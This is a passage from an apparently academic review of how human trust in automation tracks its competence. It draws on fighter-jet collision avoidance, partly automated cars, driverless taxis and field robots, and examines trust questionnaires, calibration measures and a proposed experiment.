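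The saves may also have changed how much pilots thought they needed the system. Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, surveyed 142 F-16 pilots and found evidence for a model of acceptance that includes how useful and easy to use they found Auto-GCAS. A pilot can believe that the system works and still see no point in it if he thinks he will never pass out. Ocho usually had tunnel vision before he came close to passing out, but that day he had no warning.

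### Nuisance activations and knowledge of the design

Trust kept rising even though a new kind of unwanted activation worried pilots in the second year. By the third year, engineers had a fix on the way, and pilots understood when the problem would occur and could do something about it. Early errors had also caused uncertainty in the first year, and Lyons says the key was knowing what had caused them, along with technical information. Pilots who know the cause of an error can limit their doubts to the conditions that produce it.

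The pilots did not need to know much about the software. Ocho's instructor, Luke O'Sullivan, told Thuloweit that he had never really thought about all the code and testing behind the system until he met its developers. His squadron had briefed him on what the system did, which can be explained in a sentence or two. Pilots could also see the chevrons close before an activation and trigger the same recovery themselves with a related function called PARS. Lyons credits PARS with making the manoeuvre familiar, including to pilots who had never needed it.

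These results have some weaknesses. Lyons describes trust in words and gives no average scores, so the size of the rise is unclear. The first large survey went out in April 2015, two months after news of the first save, so it does not show what pilots thought before any saves. Fewer pilots also took part each year, and if those who stopped answering disliked the system, the results would exaggerate the rise. The researchers also passed pilots' complaints to the engineers, who improved the system, so some of the extra trust was probably due to those improvements.

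Even if every pilot trusts the system, that trust may be poorly calibrated. Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots might fly more aggressively if they expected the system to save them, and that the chevrons could help them take bigger risks near the ground. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons when strafing, which involves diving to fire at ground targets. A clear signal to pull out could make those dives safer, or it could lead pilots to go lower. Comparing their minimum heights with and without the system would help show which happens.

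Operators of field robots could copy some of this by watching recorded missions and deliberately practising recoveries, for instance by sending a robot into a narrow gap at a test site and watching it back out. But their trust probably won't settle as it did among the F-16 pilots. Auto-GCAS has a map of the terrain and performs one manoeuvre, while a search robot starts without a map and makes many kinds of decision. The Air Force had also installed Auto-GCAS on more than 600 aircraft by 2016, whereas a search team may own only a handful of robots.

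### Drivers who stop watching

Auto-GCAS backs up the pilot, so a pilot who trusts it should keep flying as before. Drivers of partly automated cars have a job closer to supervising robots, because they must back up the automation. A Level 2 system, the highest level of automation in most cars on sale, combines adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, with steering that keeps the car in its lane. The driver must still watch the road all the time.

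In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) measured how drivers' behaviour changed as they got used to driving automation. They counted drivers as disengaged if they were handling a phone or other electronics, or had taken their hands off the wheel. Twenty volunteers each drove a Range Rover Evoque or a Volvo S90. According to Automotive Fleet, ten of them drove a car with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system.

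*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that drivers were at first about equally attentive with and without automation. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to be disengaged as at the start, and over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Few people take both hands off the wheel when driving manually, so even occasional lapses with Pilot Assist could produce a large ratio.

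Ten drivers is a small group, but the same researchers later followed a larger one, also for four weeks, in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025). According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, they collected the data over three years from 29 volunteers driving a 2017 Volvo S90. IIHS concludes from this and a companion study that not all drivers pay attention as they should.

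Growing trust is an obvious explanation for the change in the first trial, but not the only one. Drivers relax as they get used to any new car, although this can't explain why they became more disengaged with Pilot Assist than in manual driving. They also choose when to switch the system on, and may do so mainly on easy stretches of road or when they want to use their phones. *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving* cites several studies in which experienced users used the automation to help them do other things. A driver could do that without trusting the system any more than in the first week.

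### When less monitoring is justified

How closely people should watch a machine depends on how often it fails, how much harm a failure does, and whether watching would prevent the harm. An operator who looks away for a minute from a search robot that is stuck but in no danger usually loses only that minute. A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 60 metres in the two seconds it takes to read a message. The same success rate can therefore justify much less monitoring of the robot than of the car.

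For Level 2 cars, the drop in attention was not justified, because their systems cannot replace the driver at any point. *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving* says that these systems often require drivers to intervene rapidly, for example when the car drifts out of its lane, misses an object ahead or suddenly stops steering.

A month of commuting may not teach a driver where his car's automation fails. He may see it drift out of a lane often enough to learn where that happens, but more dangerous failures are probably rarer. If the car fails to detect an obstacle once every 5,000 kilometres on average, a driver who covers 1,000 kilometres in a month has an 82 percent chance of seeing no such failure. Over a year of 12,000 kilometres he should expect two or three, and by then he may have got used to looking at his phone.

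Drivers with good reason to monitor the system less would do so selectively. A driver who had learned which roads the system handled badly would watch more closely there, even if he relaxed a little elsewhere, whereas one who was merely used to the car would relax everywhere. Researchers could look for this difference by comparing drivers' attention on roads the system handles well and badly. Hand position and phone use are only rough signs of attention, so a reaction test would help. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) gave such a test to 30 drivers on two stretches of highway, one more demanding than the other, before they took Level 2 cars home for six to eight weeks. Repeating the test at the end of such a period would show whether attention had fallen more on one road than on the other.

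The car trials are a warning for field robotics because the participants did a job similar to supervising a robot, and their behaviour changed within a month. Robot operators' behaviour is unlikely to change by the same amount. A commuter has one car and little to do while it drives well, but an operator who looks away from one of four robots may be watching another that needs help more. The operator's screen can also alert him to a stuck robot in time for him to act, whereas a warning in a car may come too late.

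### People who ride in driverless taxis

Passengers in driverless taxis can do little except watch. Few people have ridden in one. In a Pew Research Center survey of US adults in February 2026, 5% said they had ridden in a driverless car (*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). Batur and Pendyala put the share at about 7%, from a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026.

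Riders may trust driverless taxis more because of what they learned by riding, or they may have ridden because they already trusted the technology. Willingness to try one varies by sex and age. In a 2025 Marist Poll survey of 1,542 US adults, 58 percent of men and 31 percent of women said they would take a driverless taxi. Half of those aged 60 or over said they were not likely at all to take one, compared with 13 percent of those under 30.

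Self-selection alone can produce a large gap in trust between riders and everyone else. Suppose that 450 of 1,000 people are willing to ride and rate their trust at 70 out of 100, while the other 550 are unwilling and rate it at 30. Fifty of the willing people take a ride, and their trust doesn't change. The riders still average 70, while the non-riders, who include 400 willing people, average 47. A survey would show a gap of 23 points even though riding had no effect.

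*Self-Driving Taxi Concerns Revealed by JD Power Survey* (Hope, 2023) describes a survey by the market research company J.D. Power that was billed as the first to cover both riders and non-riders. Such surveys can measure the difference in trust between the two groups but cannot explain it. Asking the same people before and after their first ride would be better, though it would still cover only people who were willing to ride. People who had a bad first ride may also stop using the service, so a survey of regular riders would miss them.

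Researchers could get a clearer answer by offering free rides to a random half of a large group and later measuring everyone's trust. If 40 percent accept, nobody else rides, and average trust ends up 4 points higher in the half offered rides, then riding raised trust by about 10 points among those who accepted. The comparison has to include the people who declined, because leaving them out would bring back self-selection.

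The trust that passengers gain from riding in a self-driving car might not be justified. A passenger who takes 20 trips without a crash learns whether the car brakes smoothly and stops in sensible places, which matters for comfort but is weak evidence about rare crashes. Crash statistics for the whole fleet would be much stronger evidence.

General knowledge does not seem to raise trust much either. Pavlov, in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*, reports that 58 percent of Americans in J.D. Power's 2026 survey could correctly define full automation, up from 43 percent two years earlier, but the company's confidence index did not change. Someone can know what full automation means without knowing how any particular car works or how safe it is, so there was no strong reason for confidence to rise.

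Low trust in driverless taxis may also partly reflect low trust in taxis generally. In a Los Angeles County survey reported by LAist, 9 percent of people felt safe in a driverless taxi and 12 percent in a car ordered through an app, compared with 27 percent when driving themselves. Most of the gap between driverless taxis and driving themselves was therefore also present when a human stranger drove. Operators of search robots may likewise prefer to drive because they like being in control, and seeing a more competent robot might not change that.

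Self-selection is less of a problem for the other evidence. The Air Force put Auto-GCAS in the pilots' aircraft whether or not they wanted it, and the experiment required the Brisbane operators to watch the robots. Self-selection would become a problem if a fire service let its operators choose whether to use autonomy and then compared the trust of users and non-users. The service could avoid this by choosing at random which operators start first, and it could still train the rest a few weeks later.

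## Measuring trust and its match with competence

Most researchers measure operators' trust with a questionnaire after the interaction, as Heron and Lau (2026) note in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*. To find out whether that trust matches the robot's competence, researchers also need to know what operators expect of the robot, when they intervene, and how well the robot performs on its own.

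### Three questionnaires

The best-known trust questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). The researchers asked 120 students how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust. They kept 30 of the words and had people judge how similar each was to the others. They then grouped similar words and wrote a statement for each group. For example, "sneaky" and "steal" became "The system behaves in an underhanded manner".

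People using the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction) estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in certain ways. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), by Malle and Ullman, separates trust in a robot's performance from moral trust. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the 20 words in the MDMT's second version, in five groups: reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent. The transparent group includes "sincere" and "candid", so a high score on it means the robot seems honest, not that it shows people its plans.

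| Questionnaire | What people rate | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | 12 statements, such as "The system is dependable" | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) | Usually one average, after reversing the five negative statements |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI | 40 items, such as how often the robot will "function successfully" | 0 to 100 percent of the time | One average, after reversing the negative items |
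| MDMT, version 2 | 20 words, such as "skilled" and "sincere" | A number, or a box for words that do not fit | Five averages of four words each |

The HRI Scale Database at George Mason University lists whether the paper behind each scale reports 13 things, such as a definition of trust or a test of reliability. The paper for the Jian scale reports six of them, the one for the Trust Perception Scale-HRI reports four, and the one for the first version of the MDMT reports eight. A low count may only mean that the evidence is in another publication. The database's more serious criticism of the Jian scale is that people rated single words while the researchers were developing it, and it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements.

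Jian and colleagues called their scale a proposal and suggested validating it by making a system perform worse, to see whether people's ratings and their use of the system fell together. The MDMT's developers tested whether ratings changed with new information, but they did this online, using written descriptions of robots. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) warns that a measure tested this way may not work reliably when people interact with an actual robot.

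### Leading statements and poor fits

A trust score can mislead even when every answer is honest. Suppose an experienced operator thinks that a robot falls far too often. On the Jian scale, he gives it 2 out of 7 for confidence, security, dependability, reliability and trust. He rates his wariness at 6, and his suspicion and the chance of harm at 4. But he gives 1 for deception and 1 for underhandedness because he sees neither in the robot, 4 for integrity because the word means little for a machine, and 7 for familiarity. With the negative items reverse-scored, his average is 3.75, close to the midpoint of the scale. Without these last four items, it would be 2.5.

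The Trust Perception Scale has a similar problem. Its score is a percentage, but it isn't directly comparable with a robot's success rate because it also covers communication. Three of the 11 items that the database could identify in the short version concern communication. An operator who gives a quiet robot 10 percent on those three and 90 percent on the other eight has an average of 68 percent across the 11, even if he expects nine missions in ten to succeed.

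In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (2021), people could mark items as not applicable. After reading about a robot that guided an evacuation, some did so for items such as "This robot is principled". The rate was different when the scenario was a game with a humanoid robot. People also chose the midpoint or 0 percent for items that did not fit. Overall scores stayed about the same, but researchers cannot tell whether an answer of 0 percent means "never" or "this question makes no sense". The MDMT avoids this problem with an opt-out box. Under the HRI Scale Database instructions, a ticked box counts as a missing answer.

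Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* that a robot can disappoint people but cannot betray them, so researchers who borrow ideas from trust between people may be studying something else. That is a good reason to keep moral items out of a measure of calibration, but not to drop them altogether. Participants in the Bristol experiment called robots that stopped answering rude or selfish, and moral items would help detect such reactions.

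The original version of the Jian scale is also skewed towards positive ratings, as Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*. The bias may matter little when researchers compare two robots, if it raises both scores equally, but it matters much more when they want to know whether trust is too high.

Averaging all twelve statements may also combine two different attitudes. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because the more strongly people linked a word to one, the less they linked it to the other, with a correlation of about −0.95. This shows that the words have opposite meanings, but someone can still be confident in a robot's driving and wary of having it near people. In *To trust or distrust AI*, 1,485 people rated trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and two factors, trust and distrust, fitted their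 answers better than one.

Trust scales also do not all measure the same thing. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared the Jian scale with one based on Lee and See's theory and found that they measured different constructs. Researchers also alter the scales, which can undo earlier validation, as *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) points out. Heron and Lau, for example, kept 12 of the 40 Trust Perception items and reworded them for their robot.

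### One rating at the end

A questionnaire given only at the end of a session can miss changes in trust along the way. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), people completed the MDMT trust questionnaire after each of five stages with a small humanoid robot. Their moral trust fell after the robot did something meant to damage it, and overall trust rose again after the robot tried to repair the damage. The researchers found no significant change in performance trust, but they had usable data from only 14 people, so they could easily have missed one.

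Final ratings can also be less sensitive than earlier ones. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment on skin-lesion software, people rated individual predictions and then completed a 30-item trust scale. The cases and the introduction together explained 11.8 percent of the variation in the earlier ratings but only 2.6 percent in the final scale.

People rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. The three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so people hardly distinguished between them. This makes trust hard to study as a separate attitude, but it suggests that researchers measuring calibration could ask people how accurate they expect a system to be and lose little information.

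### Feeling able to predict a robot

Researchers can also measure perceived transparency with a questionnaire. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, developed a scale called TOROS, on which people rate 26 statements from 1 to 7. Ten statements are about illegibility ("The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me"), seven are about explanations, and nine are about predictability ("I feel confident in predicting the robot's next moves").

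The researchers first tested the statements on 322 people, who saw pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station. They then showed 901 people videos of a humanoid robot whose behavior was either more or less transparent. The more transparent version scored about two standard deviations higher, so the scale can detect large differences.

The robot's explanations, legibility and predictability varied separately across the pictures. Explanations affected the ratings of predictability more than the robot's predictability did. After allowing for other influences, explanations accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in these ratings, and the robot's predictability for 7 percent. The explanations may have helped people foresee what the robot would do, or they may just have been easier to notice in a picture. They may also have made people feel able to predict the robot when they could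 not.

The scale cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because nobody had to make a prediction. A researcher could easily test an operator's understanding by pausing a recorded mission as a robot reaches a junction and asking which way it will go. The researcher should compare the operator's score with that of a simple guess, such as always answering "straight on". If robots go straight on at 70 percent of junctions, an operator who is right 70 percent of the time may know nothing about how they choose.

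The test should include cases where a plausible but wrong theory leads to a different prediction from the right one. The Brisbane operator, for example, probably misunderstood how the robots chose where to go, but could still have predicted their behavior correctly for most of a mission.

### What operators do

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with questionnaires by recording operators' behaviour. The simplest measure is the intervention rate, which is how often an operator takes over per hour or per opportunity. Researchers can also record how long the operator leaves a robot unattended, or how often the operator follows its recommendations (compliance).

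Different measures of trust may give conflicting results. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people worked online with a partner they believed was an AI, a robot or a human. They relied on the robot 28 percent of the time and on the human 22 percent, and they gave the robot a higher MDMT score, but their trust ratings during the task were higher for the human. With only 33 or 34 people in each group, all three differences could be due to chance. Still, researchers using only one of these measures could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which one they chose.

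Behaviour also changes for reasons other than trust:

- **Workload.** An operator with four robots may leave one alone because another needs help. The aviators who took part in the flight simulation used automation more when they were busy, whatever they said about trusting it.
- **Boredom.** An operator with one reliable robot and nothing else to do may take the joystick just to be useful. One of the Brisbane operators found watching frustrating because he wanted to help.
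- **Rules.** Neither Brisbane operator could intervene when he was watching, so an intervention rate of zero in those missions says nothing about trust.
- **Responsibility.** An operator who will have to explain a broken robot to his employer may take over from a robot that he expects to succeed. If his employer is more likely to blame him for a crash while he is driving, he may do the reverse.

An intervention rate is therefore most informative when researchers hold these conditions constant and change only the robot's competence. Even then, the same low rate may be right for one robot and much too low for another.

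### Leaving a robot alone for too long

*Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003) presents a method that could help show how long is too long to leave a robot unattended. Neglect tolerance describes how a robot's expected performance changes once the operator turns to something else, and it depends on how the operator controls the robot and how complex the surroundings are. A robot under direct remote control performs worse almost at once, while an autonomous robot's performance may hardly change.

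To measure it, Crandall and colleagues had 13 people guide simulated robots to goals. Once someone chose to leave a robot, the computer kept them away from it for a set time while they controlled a second robot or did arithmetic. Operators who can return whenever they like usually do so before things go badly wrong, so without this restriction the researchers would have learned little about what happens after long neglect.

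They also measured interface efficiency, which is how quickly performance recovers when the operator returns. The two measures together show how often an operator must attend to a robot, and for how long, to keep its performance above a chosen minimum. The share of time that one robot needs is its robot attention demand:

Robot attention demand = time attending / (time attending + time neglecting)

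Suppose a robot needs 30 seconds of attention and can then work well alone for 60 seconds. Its attention demand is 30 / 90, or one third. One operator can manage at most three such robots, because four would need 133 percent of the operator's time.

Crandall and colleagues used these measurements to predict how fast 23 other users could complete missions with three robots. The predictions were good except for the hardest missions, where people did much better than predicted because they found ways to cope that the model did not account for.

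The paper does not discuss trust, but researchers could compare a robot's neglect tolerance with the time that operators actually leave it alone. Suppose its performance stays acceptable without attention for six minutes on open ground but for only one minute among rubble. An operator who checks it every two minutes in both places may be undertrusting it on open ground and overtrusting it among rubble.

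Before blaming overtrust, researchers would have to check that the operator had time to look sooner. If he has four robots that each need a third of his attention, he must neglect at least one for too long, however little he trusts it. Researchers would also need to know where he was looking, because they cannot tell from a log of commands whether he ignored a robot or watched it closely without sending any. The result also depends on the minimum performance they choose. A lower minimum makes a longer neglect time acceptable, so the same behaviour may no longer look like overtrust.

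### Comparing predictions with results

The most direct way to measure how well trust matches competence is to ask operators, before each run, how likely the robot is to succeed, and then compare their predictions with its success rate. Predictions capture only part of trust, because an operator can expect a robot to succeed and still feel uneasy about it.

Suppose a robot succeeds in nine of ten runs on easy ground and three of ten on hard ground, or 60 percent overall. (Ten runs on each kind of ground would give only a rough estimate of its true success rate there.) Three operators, Ann, Ben and Cara, predict the results.

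| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction on easy ground (actual: 90%) | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Prediction on hard ground (actual: 30%) | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Average prediction minus actual average (points) | 0 | −10 | +20 |
| Average size of error (points) | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Gap between easy and hard ground (actual: 60 points) | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

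Ann's predictions are exactly right on average, but they are off by 30 points on both kinds of ground because she undertrusts the robot where it is good and overtrusts it where it is poor. Ben is too pessimistic everywhere, but his predictions are much more useful. The difference between his predictions for the two kinds of ground matches the real difference in the robot's performance, so his resolution is excellent.

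The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, summarises accuracy over many predictions. It is the average squared difference between the prediction for each run and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Even someone who knew the true success rates of 90 and 30 percent would score 0.15, because nobody can tell which runs will fail.

Forecasters would call an operator perfectly calibrated if she gave every run a 60 percent chance of success and exactly 60 percent succeeded, even if the robot did much better on some types of ground than on others. For field robots, trust also needs to match the robot's competence on each type of ground. Researchers who report that trust was calibrated should therefore say whether they checked each type separately.

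Researchers also have to choose a measure of competence. In the missions that the Brisbane operators watched, the robots found 82 percent of the objects, but only four of the six missions had no safety event. An operator who expected 80 percent success would be about right for objects but too optimistic about safety. Similarly, Ventura and colleagues found that average trust in their software was close to its accuracy on the cases that people saw, but not to several other standard measures of its performance.

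A human-robot team's result can be a poor measure of the robot's competence. Heron and Lau had people solve puzzles with a talking robot. In the main analysis, which covered 24 people, those whose robot offered encouragement and help without being asked gave it 77 on the Trust Perception Scale, against 59 for a robot that mostly answered questions. Their puzzle scores were not significantly better, at 66 percent against 60. Some of the extra trust may still have been justified, because the more responsive robot gave helpful guidance in 84 percent of exchanges, against 68 percent for the other, and was unhelpful less often. The puzzle scores also depended on how well people reasoned.

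Beltrão and colleagues proposed cut-offs for interpreting trust scores, based on surveys of 938 people who had watched short videos about facial recognition or biometric payments. People completed a nine-item scale and chose a phrase to describe their trust, and the researchers used the phrases to set the cut-offs. They didn't measure how well the systems worked, so the cut-offs help interpret what people mean by a score but can't be used to judge whether the score is too high.

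### What wrong predictions cost

How much an error matters depends on what the operator does because of it. Suppose an intervention takes five minutes and always gets the robot through, while a failure wastes 20 minutes. Leaving the robot alone wastes, on average, 20 minutes multiplied by the chance of failure, so intervening saves time when the chance of success is below 75 percent. If all three operators act on their predictions, their 20 runs turn out as follows.

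| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Needless interventions | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Missed interventions | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Minutes lost | 100 | 70 | 160 |

Despite his errors of 10 points, Ben loses no more time than someone who knew the true success rates, because both would intervene only on hard ground. Ann and Cara make errors of the same average size, but Cara loses an hour more because her errors lead her to miss interventions. If a failure destroyed the robot and wasted 1,000 minutes, all three should intervene every time, and their behaviour would not show how their trust differs.

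This simple decision-theoretic measure of reliance compares what people do with the best anyone could do with the same information. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a more formal framework by Guo and colleagues, which assumes known costs and benefits, ideal updating of beliefs and an optimal benchmark. It also cites Hullman and colleagues, who showed that experiments on AI advice often leave the decision underspecified. If participants do not know how bad a failure would be, researchers cannot tell whether they intervened too often.

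### Using one measure for both trust and reliance

Benk and Sokol mainly criticize how researchers use the idea of calibrated trust. They accept that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but say that researchers measure them in largely the same way. For example, researchers have used the number of times a person follows an AI's advice as a sign of both. A study that does this could not detect people like the Patriot operators, who followed a system they had reason to doubt.

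Recording predictions as well as actions avoids this problem. Suppose Ann still predicts 60 percent for every run but never intervenes, because her employer discourages it. She now loses 160 minutes. She would have lost 100 if she had acted on her own predictions, and someone who knew the true rates and acted on them would lose 70. Of the 90 minutes she could have saved, 30 are due to her inaccurate predictions and 60 to not acting on them. Teaching her to predict better would save no time until the employer changed its policy. A researcher who recorded only her behaviour would probably have concluded that she trusted the robot too much.

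Benk and Sokol also object that calibration makes sense only where someone can say which answer was correct, and where the goals and options are fixed. They imagine a hiker who takes a path that an AI correctly identifies as the shortest, then slips in a storm because the path has no shelter. Similarly, the commander of a search mission may have to decide whether one more tunnel is worth the risk of losing a robot that the team needs tomorrow, and a success rate is not enough to decide that. But whether a robot will get through a gap within five minutes has a clear answer even when the mission's goals are uncertain. Calibration can therefore be a fair test of an operator's judgment on such questions, though not of his decisions as a whole.

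### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could test whether trust follows competence by showing people recordings of robots that search on their own. They would first record two versions of the robots' software on a dozen or more courses. One version would perform well, and the other would be worse at a specific task, such as judging rough ground. The researchers could then make two displays from each recording. A basic display would show the video and the robot's position, and a detailed one would add its planned route and the areas it rates as impassable. Both displays would show the same performance, so the researchers could separate the effect of transparency from that of competence.

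Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one version of the software and one display. Suppose the detailed display raises trust in the good version by half a standard deviation and lowers trust in the poor version by the same amount. The study would need about 32 people in each of the four groups (128 in total) for an 80 percent chance of detecting this. If the display raised trust in the good version by that much but did not affect trust in the poor one, the study would need about 500 people. There are too few expert operators for either sample, so most participants would have to be rescue workers or trained volunteers.

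Everyone would complete a trust questionnaire before seeing the robots, which did not happen in Brisbane. Before watching each run, they would see the course and predict the robot's chance of, for example, reaching the far side within ten minutes without falling. They would see failures as often as the robots really fail, in random order, so that an early failure would not affect everyone's first impression.

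Participants watching a recording could press a button whenever they would have taken over. The recording would continue and show whether the robot managed without them, so the researchers could count needless interventions. Each press should carry a penalty, such as losing points towards a bonus, because a real intervention takes time.

In the main test, participants would predict the robot's performance on courses they had not seen, including at least one unfamiliar type of ground, without learning the results. If trust follows competence, their predictions should be higher for the good version of the software than for the poor one, and the gap should be widest on rough ground. If predictions rise by about the same amount for both versions, watching has mainly made people more comfortable with robots. If the detailed display helps, the people who used it should predict more accurately,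 whether or not they report more trust.

A third display could test whether people were responding to the content of the information or just to the amount. It would look as detailed as the real one, but its routes and warnings would come from a different run. If people trusted the robots just as much with this display, transparency would be reassuring them without helping them judge the robots. Adding it would raise the number of participants from 128 to 192.

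People who watch recordings risk nothing, so the study should end with live missions in which participants can intervene and know the penalties for interventions and failures. Half of the participants should also do a live mission before they watch any recordings. Comparing the two halves would show whether operating a robot first changes what people learn from watching, which could not be tested in Brisbane because the order was fixed. The live missions would also show whether people act on their predictions when they are holding the joystick and a robot is heading for a slope.
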